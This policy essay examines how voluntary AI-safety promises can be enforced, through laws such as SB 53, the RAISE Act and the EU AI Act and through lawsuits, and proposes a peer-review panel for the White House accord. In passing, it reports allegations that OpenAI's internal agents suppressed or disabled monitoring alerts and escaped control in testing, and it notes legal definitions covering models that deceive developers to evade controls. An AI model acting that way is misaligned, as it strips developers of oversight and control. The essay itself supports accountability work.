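Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They wanted to know when a company's promise to regulate itself led to better compliance and when it was only a gesture. Three conditions made a difference:

- Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
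- They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties.
- Companies with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their word.

The cost account of compliance can explain why surveillance helped, since surveillance raises *p*. But it also predicts that an explicit threat helps, because a threat makes the consequences of a breach look worse, and Short and Toffel found the opposite. They think heavy-handed enforcement can undermine a company's own motivation to do the right thing. A company may be less committed to a promise it made to get rid of a regulator than to one it volunteered. Alternatively, regulators may threaten the companies they have most reason to distrust, in which case those companies were already less likely to comply.

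Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. The White House accord meets their conditions only partly. The companies were not facing an imminent federal law when they signed, because Trump still opposed federal legislation, as Duball reports, but no inspectors visit AI developers as they visit factories. The finding about poor compliers suggests that a reviewer should spend more time on companies that have broken earlier promises, since signing another is least likely to make those companies reform.

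### What stands behind AI promises in December 2026

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closest to enforcing voluntary promises. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework to run a test and then skips it, the attorney general can sue, even though no law required that particular test. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

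The act's compliance rule does not cover promises made outside a company's framework, such as those in the White House accord. A company could bring its promise to hire an auditor under that rule by copying it into its framework. It could also later remove the promise, because the act allows changes if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That is weaker than advance notice, since a company could apparently change its framework on 1 March and not tell the public until 30 March.

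The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if discovery were certain, fines alone would not deter the company in the $30 million example unless it expected penalties for more than 30 violations. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The act's main value may therefore be an official finding that customers and investors take seriously.

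SB 53 also has gaps in its coverage. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it doesn't cover a developer that achieves the same abilities with less computing. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a model's escape from its developer's control usually counts only if it causes death or injury. An escape that hurts nobody can count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

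**New York's RAISE Act** does not take effect until 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it also covers a company's failure to follow its own framework and false statements about that framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office can write further reporting rules. As with SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, so people harmed by a broken promise cannot sue under the act.

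**The EU AI Act** allows much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine the developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. A fine that size would deter a breach worth $30 million to the company if the chance of paying it were above 5 percent.

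These fines are for breaking the act, so a company can't be fined for breaking a purely voluntary promise unless the same conduct violates a legal duty. However, if a developer in formal talks with the Commission offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. It can also fine a company for giving it false or misleading information. But the act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far this exemption covers developers' internal agents.

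Consumer protection law mainly concerns false statements. A company that advertises "we test every model before release" while skipping tests is deceiving its customers. A company that promised to start testing next year and then changed its mind may not be deceiving them, unless it never meant to keep the promise or kept advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so a penalty can take years. In 2012 Facebook settled the commission's charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and accepted an order to stop misleading users. It paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order.

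States have moved faster against AI developers. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). California's November suit also relies on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes, take profits from the alleged violations and make each of the two defendants pay $2,500 per violation.

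The total will depend on how the court counts violations. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if it counted each of 80 testing incidents once, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. The public nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, because it concerns the danger that OpenAI's conduct created. The same is true of a class action that Duball describes, which accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face attack.

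Securities law protects investors from false statements that matter to the value of their shares, but it does not require a company to keep its safety promises. Courts tend to dismiss claims about vague assurances, such as "safety is our priority", but they can take specific ones seriously. Investors in Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch mine, sued over its safety claims, and the company that had bought Massey settled for $265 million. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports. Such warnings help protect a company from later suits, so securities law gives it a reason to disclose risks.

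Customers, staff and insurers can react to a broken promise even if nobody lied about it. A bank that buys access to a model can write the safety commitment into its contract and cancel if the developer breaks it. Engineers can leave for a competitor. An insurer can charge an unaudited developer more or refuse to cover it, although the richest developers may be able to do without insurance.

Investors can also sell their shares, and even a small fall in price could cost more than any fine under SB 53. Mining companies lost 0.41 percent of their value on average after reporting an imminent danger order. The same percentage of OpenAI's reported $1.4 trillion valuation would be about $5.7 billion. But those orders came from inspectors who could close the mine, so investors would probably react less to an unenforced finding. There is still little direct evidence that AI developers lose customers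 or staff when they break safety promises.

| Source of pressure | Does it cover a broken promise? | Does it cover a false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the promise is in the company's required framework | Yes, with a good-faith exception |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if the promise is in the framework | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Only if the conduct also breaks the act or the Commission made the promise binding | Yes, if made to the Commission |
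| Consumer law | Seldom, unless the promise was deceptive | Yes |
| Securities law | No | Yes, if it matters to investors |
| Customers, staff and insurers | Yes, if they choose to act or a contract allows it | Yes |

Because so many of these laws concern false statements, quarterly statements signed by an executive would be useful for more than promises about internal models. If a company skips an outside test it promised and says nothing, most of these laws may not apply. If an executive has to sign a statement that the test took place, the company must admit the breach, refuse to sign, or make a false statement that regulators and investors can use against it.

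Officials can sometimes get firmer promises when a company needs something from them. When OpenAI wanted to restructure, the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized". Those words alone would be hard to enforce because, like a promise to take testing seriously, they are too vague for anyone to easily show that the company broke them.

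### When penalties discourage promises and disclosure

Penalties can also make companies more secretive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI's published research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Lawyers at other developers may advise them to publish less about their own failures.

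But the same case shows how little voluntary disclosure can reveal. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of losing control of agents during testing, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. If both figures use the same definition, the public knew about no more than a third of them. The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, which suggests that even the threat of a lawsuit did not produce full openness.

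Companies can avoid penalties by promising less, as players did in the climate experiment with automatic fines. Anthropic and OpenAI have already separated their legal frameworks from their more detailed voluntary ones. Suppose a company expects a promise to bring $50 million in goodwill and cost $40 million to keep, but thinks it has a 20 percent chance of breaking the promise by accident. Without a penalty, it comes out $10 million ahead. A $100 million penalty for any breach would cost it another $20 million on average, so it would be better off promising nothing.

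A penalty does less damage if it is smaller for breaches that the company discloses. Suppose the company would lose $10 million for an accidental breach that it disclosed promptly and $100 million for one that it hid. It could still expect to come out $8 million ahead by making the promise and disclosing any accidental breach. After an accident, it would also have good reason to disclose the breach, since hiding it would cost $40 million on average if the chance of discovery were 40 percent.

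This leniency has to exclude deliberate breaches. Otherwise a company that could gain $30 million by skipping a test would skip it, disclose that it had, and accept the $10 million loss. American pilots can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting a violation to a confidential safety program within ten days, but only if the violation was unintentional. A reviewer of an AI developer would need internal messages and release records to tell whether a breach was deliberate.

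## A review cycle for the White House accord

Governments designed the UN committees and the Working Group on Bribery to review other governments. The six companies in the White House accord differ from governments in several ways that affect which parts of these systems would work for them.

The accord has only six companies, while the UN has nearly 200 member states, so one panel could review every company twice a year. But a company whose engineer examines a rival in March might be examined by that rival's engineer in September, which gives both companies a reason to be lenient. And if one company withdraws, the accord loses a sixth of its members.

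AI developers also release new models every few months, while the Working Group on Bribery takes five to seven years to review all its members. The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. At the UN committees' average speed, a decision on that complaint would come in 2030.

Outsiders know less about AI developers than about governments, especially about the models that a company keeps for internal work. Developers also compete commercially, so one that spends three more weeks on testing may lose customers, while a government loses little by taking that long to answer a committee.

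Finally, AI companies have no electorate, so pressure has to come from customers, investors, directors, employees and state attorneys general.

### Which features transfer

| Feature | Does it transfer? | What must change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | Yes | Six months instead of four years, with an extra report before each major model | Middling, but nobody has tested such a short cycle |
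| Public questioning | Partly | Questions about security move to a private session | Low, because no study separates questioning from the rest of a review |
| Shadow reports | Partly | Employees need protection, since outsiders can't test internal models | Low for conduct, though committees clearly use them |
| Follow-up | Yes | Every review starts with the previous recommendations | Middling and indirect: repeated reviews of torture had a clearer effect than single ones |
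| Peer examiners | Partly | Peers are a minority and don't see trade secrets | Mixed: the best result came from countries with prosecutors |
| Independent audit | Yes | The company neither chooses nor directly pays the auditor | High for truthful reports, low for better conduct without penalties |
| Complaints | Yes | No victim is necessary, and a decision takes 60 days | Low: states often ignore findings, and wider effects are small |

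Follow-up and a fixed cycle are the easiest parts to adopt, because they need no secret information and little money. Peer examination has the weakest evidence behind it, but it still belongs in the design because engineers from other developers will recognize excuses that an outsider might accept.

These grades apply to the parts separately. Researchers mostly studied whole packages, and nobody has tried this combination on AI developers.

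### Six months from report to follow-up

The following cycle is an illustration. The companies have agreed only to its auditor and board committee, which the accord already requires.

1. **Day 0:** The company files a report on every promise it has made under the accord and in its own safety framework. It lists every model that more than 100 employees have used, and an executive signs it.
2. **Day 14:** Outside groups and employees finish sending in evidence, and the panel sends its questions.
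3. **Days 21 to 42:** Four reviewers spend a week reading, a week at the company's offices, and a week holding a public hearing and drafting.
4. **Day 49:** The company returns any factual corrections.
5. **Day 60:** The panel publishes a finding that each promise was met, missed or not shown, with a few specific recommendations.
6. **Day 90:** The company replies in public, giving a date for each recommendation it accepts and a reason for each one it rejects.
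7. **Day 180:** The next report begins with what the company did about those recommendations.

A six-month review cycle is a compromise between the pace of AI development and the time a company needs to make changes. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the certifier AIUC already offer a joint service that retests AI agents every quarter. However, a test of an agent is easier to repeat than a review of a whole company.

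A company would also file a short report before releasing a major model or giving it to more than 100 employees. A model would count as major if it outscored the company's last reviewed model on tests the panel chose. The report would list the tests the company had promised, who ran each one and when, and any it had skipped. The panel would not approve or delay models, because the accord gives nobody that power and rivals who jointly decided to delay one could break antitrust law.

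The four reviewers could be a technical evaluator, an assurance professional, a specialist on loan from a government institute, and an engineer from another signatory. At least one should have worked on the company's previous review. The OECD seeks the same continuity when it chooses examiners for its Working Group on Bribery. Peers may excuse a weakness they share, and the OECD's procedures address this by requiring permanent staff to note in the draft report if examiners depart from how other reviews treated an issue. This matters most when the examiner's own country handles the issue in the same way as the country under review. An AI panel's staff should also check whether the visiting engineer's employer skips the same tests as the company under review.

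The panel also needs a way to respond to a company that keeps breaking the same promise. The Working Group on Bribery can list an overdue recommendation online until the country carries it out or events make it obsolete. It can publicly refuse to let a country move on to the next phase of review. It can also advise extra scrutiny of a country's companies, but it must first warn the country in private. An AI panel could do all of this without legal powers. For example, it could publish a list of overdue recommendations for corporate customers to check before they renew a contract.

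### What it would cost

Six companies, two reviews a year and four reviewers for three weeks each make

6 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 144 reviewer-weeks a year.

If a new review began each month, the same four people could do all six, each working 36 weeks. The visiting engineer would have to change, though, since nobody should examine their own employer. Because the six results would come out on different days, the panel should publish a combined table twice a year.

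Reviewing the reports on new models would take another 36 weeks, for a total of 180, if each company produced three major models a year and two reviewers spent a week on each report. At an assumed $10,000 a week, reviewers would cost $1.8 million. A permanent staff of six at $250,000 each would bring the total to $3.3 million, or $550,000 per company. Even if the true figure were three times as high, the six companies could easily afford it. The external audits would be a separate and probably larger expense.

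The companies' staff would spend more time on the reviews than the panel would. If ten employees worked on each review for three weeks, the six companies would use 360 staff-weeks a year, two and a half times as many as the panel. Some of those employees would otherwise be testing models, which is a good reason to keep the questionnaire short.

Finding reviewers may be harder than paying them. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for one of the six companies or own shares in one. The panel should collect at least two years' funding in advance, so that it can offer secure jobs and no company can cut the panel's budget after a bad review. It could also copy the OECD's rule that a country that cancels a visit without good reason pays the examiners' wasted travel costs.

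### A skipped test, from May to December

Suppose one signatory has promised in its safety framework to give outside testers ten days with every new model before more than 100 employees use it. On 10 May 2027, a week before a competitor's launch, it gives a new model to 800 engineers and skips the outside test.

The process could stall on the first day. The company should report the model to the panel, but a vice president could decide that it is only an "update" and report nothing. The panel can't test a model it doesn't know about. Only the company's employees, and perhaps the testers who were expecting a booking, could notice the missing report.

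On 1 July the company files its regular report, which claims that "all major models underwent extensive testing". The report's list of models now matters because an executive has signed it, and the company leaves this model out.

An engineer sends a complaint through an outside group on 9 July, naming the test and the date. The panel gives the company two weeks to answer. It also asks the company's auditor for the access logs and test records of every model since January, so that the request doesn't reveal who complained. This request could fail too, if the auditor's contract covers only released models. Desai warns that customers can mistake a favorable but narrow report for a broader endorsement, and that a developer may press an evaluator to soften a finding. The contract should therefore let the auditor tell the panel about any such pressure.

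The reviewers begin their three weeks of work on 22 July. At the company's offices, they ask when the 800 engineers received access and compare the answer with the outside testers' records, which show a first session on 3 June. If the company refuses to show its logs, the panel cannot force it to. The reviewers should then record the promise as "not shown", name the missing logs, and publish on time. They should also ask for messages about the decision, to learn whether the company skipped the test deliberately.

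The company receives the draft on 12 August and asks the panel to delete the model's name, the dates and the word "missed". Arguments over wording could delay publication for months. The OECD limits them by requiring countries to tie corrections to specific paragraphs, and warns that this is not "an opportunity to rewrite the report". Late comments circulate separately, so they don't hold up the draft. Here the panel removes the model's name, which the public doesn't need, and keeps everything else.

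On 30 August the panel publishes its finding that the company broke its promise and filed a false report. By then engineers have been using the model for the 112 days since the breach. The review has exposed the breach but has not prevented any harm the model did in that time. If the company had honestly reported the skipped test in May, the public could have known within days.

The company replies on 29 September that it will complete the outside test by 15 October and report all internal models from then on. In late December, the reviewers begin the next review by asking the testers whether they got their ten days.

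Everyone could still ignore the finding, so the panel should send it directly to the company's board committee and to California's attorney general, who could sue under SB 53. Making that referral routine would also spare the panel from deciding which companies deserve it.

### Who should run it

| Possible host | Access to secret material | Independence from the companies | Freedom to publish criticism |
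|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Limited | High | Needs its members' agreement |
| Network of government AI institutes | Good for some members | High | Depends on ten governments |
| US task force | Very good | Uncertain | Depends on the White House |
| Industry body | Good, if rivals consent | Low | Depends on the companies |
| Independent panel | Needs help from a government | High, if it has money in advance | High, if contracts protect it |

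The OECD has the most relevant experience. It runs the anti-bribery reviews, the Hiroshima reporting framework and the system for complaints about multinational companies, so it already has rules for most of the steps in the cycle. But its peer reviews examine governments, and it has little experience checking what AI companies report.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would bring technical skill. The governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration recognized the network's role in making evaluation results "more comparable and accessible", according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. But that role concerns tests of models, and judging whether a company kept its commitments would be new work for the network. Most of the accord's signatories also did not sign the declaration.

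The US government can handle secrets better than any other host. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites its classified intelligence, its expertise in cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear defense, and its secure computing facilities, and argues that no private company could replicate them. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published the proposal on 2 June 2026, nearly four months before the accord, so it supports a role for the government in general rather than for the task force. The task force has its own advantages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, as Stan reports, and it has already persuaded the companies to accept deadlines.

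The task force may not last long enough to complete a review cycle. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due. The task force has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report covering "model control and accountability", in which the council could recommend a permanent reviewer. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

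A larger concern is whether a government host would publish bad news. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration was withholding the text of another voluntary framework for AI developers. The Jerusalem Post reports that the December meeting on the accord ended with the task force and the companies jointly reassuring the public that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be right, but a body that issues reassurances together with the companies would find it awkward to announce a month later that one of those companies had broken its promise.

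The case for an industry body is that developers understand the technology and can change their rules quickly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes the accord as a path toward "a self-regulation standard" and considers it in many ways a positive step. The signatories could also discuss the panel's findings at the regular meetings on standards that Mascellino mentions. The nuclear industry's institute is the best precedent, but its members were seldom commercial rivals. Duball quotes Jensen Huang telling reporters after signing the accord that developers are "moving together as one". Such unity would help them agree on standards, but it is a drawback in a group of examiners.

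An independent panel is the best choice, mainly because this system's only power is publication, and every other host would need someone's permission to publish. The panel would have to start from scratch, without security clearances or any hold over the companies. The other candidates could fill some of these gaps. A government institute could lend it a cleared specialist and a secure room, the OECD's procedures could serve as a first draft of its rules, and the Frontier Model Forum could collect the companies' contributions. The companies would have to sign contracts that guarantee access, fix the dates and give the panel the final say on publication. If they refused, the panel could still review them from public evidence, though its findings on internal models would mostly be "not shown".

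### Signs that the review has become a ritual

A panel can meet every deadline and still achieve nothing. One way to check is to estimate how many breaches it misses, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that the panel finds 8 breaches in a year, that journalists and whistleblowers independently find 5, and that 2 breaches are on both lists. The panel has then found 2 of the 5 breaches that others discovered, or 40 percent. If it finds 40 percent of all breaches, the total is about

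8 × 5 / 2 = 20

The two lists together contain 11 different breaches, so about 9 remain unknown. This is only a rough guess because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low because both groups will tend to find the breaches that are easiest to discover. But if the overlap falls year after year while the panel's count stays the same, the panel is probably losing track of what the companies do.

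Other signs are easier to see:

- Recommendations begin with "continue" or "consider", or the same ones return in every review without a new date.
- Companies send lawyers and public relations staff to the hearings in place of the people who run the tests.
- Every promise is "met", but the promises have become weaker. The panel should keep the original text of each one and publish any changes beside its verdicts.
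- Reports grow longer while the number of figures in them shrinks.
- No employee has complained for a year. The panel could ask a random sample of staff whether they know how to complain and would feel safe doing so.
- The panel publishes its findings after the company has already replaced the model they concern.
- A company mentions in its advertising that the panel has reviewed it but doesn't link to the findings.

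The people who run the panel will be slow to notice these signs because their jobs depend on the panel. The founding agreement could close it after two years unless an outside evaluator recommends keeping it. The evaluator should ask each company's engineers to name something they now do differently because of a review, then check the records for whether the change began before or after the panel asked for it.
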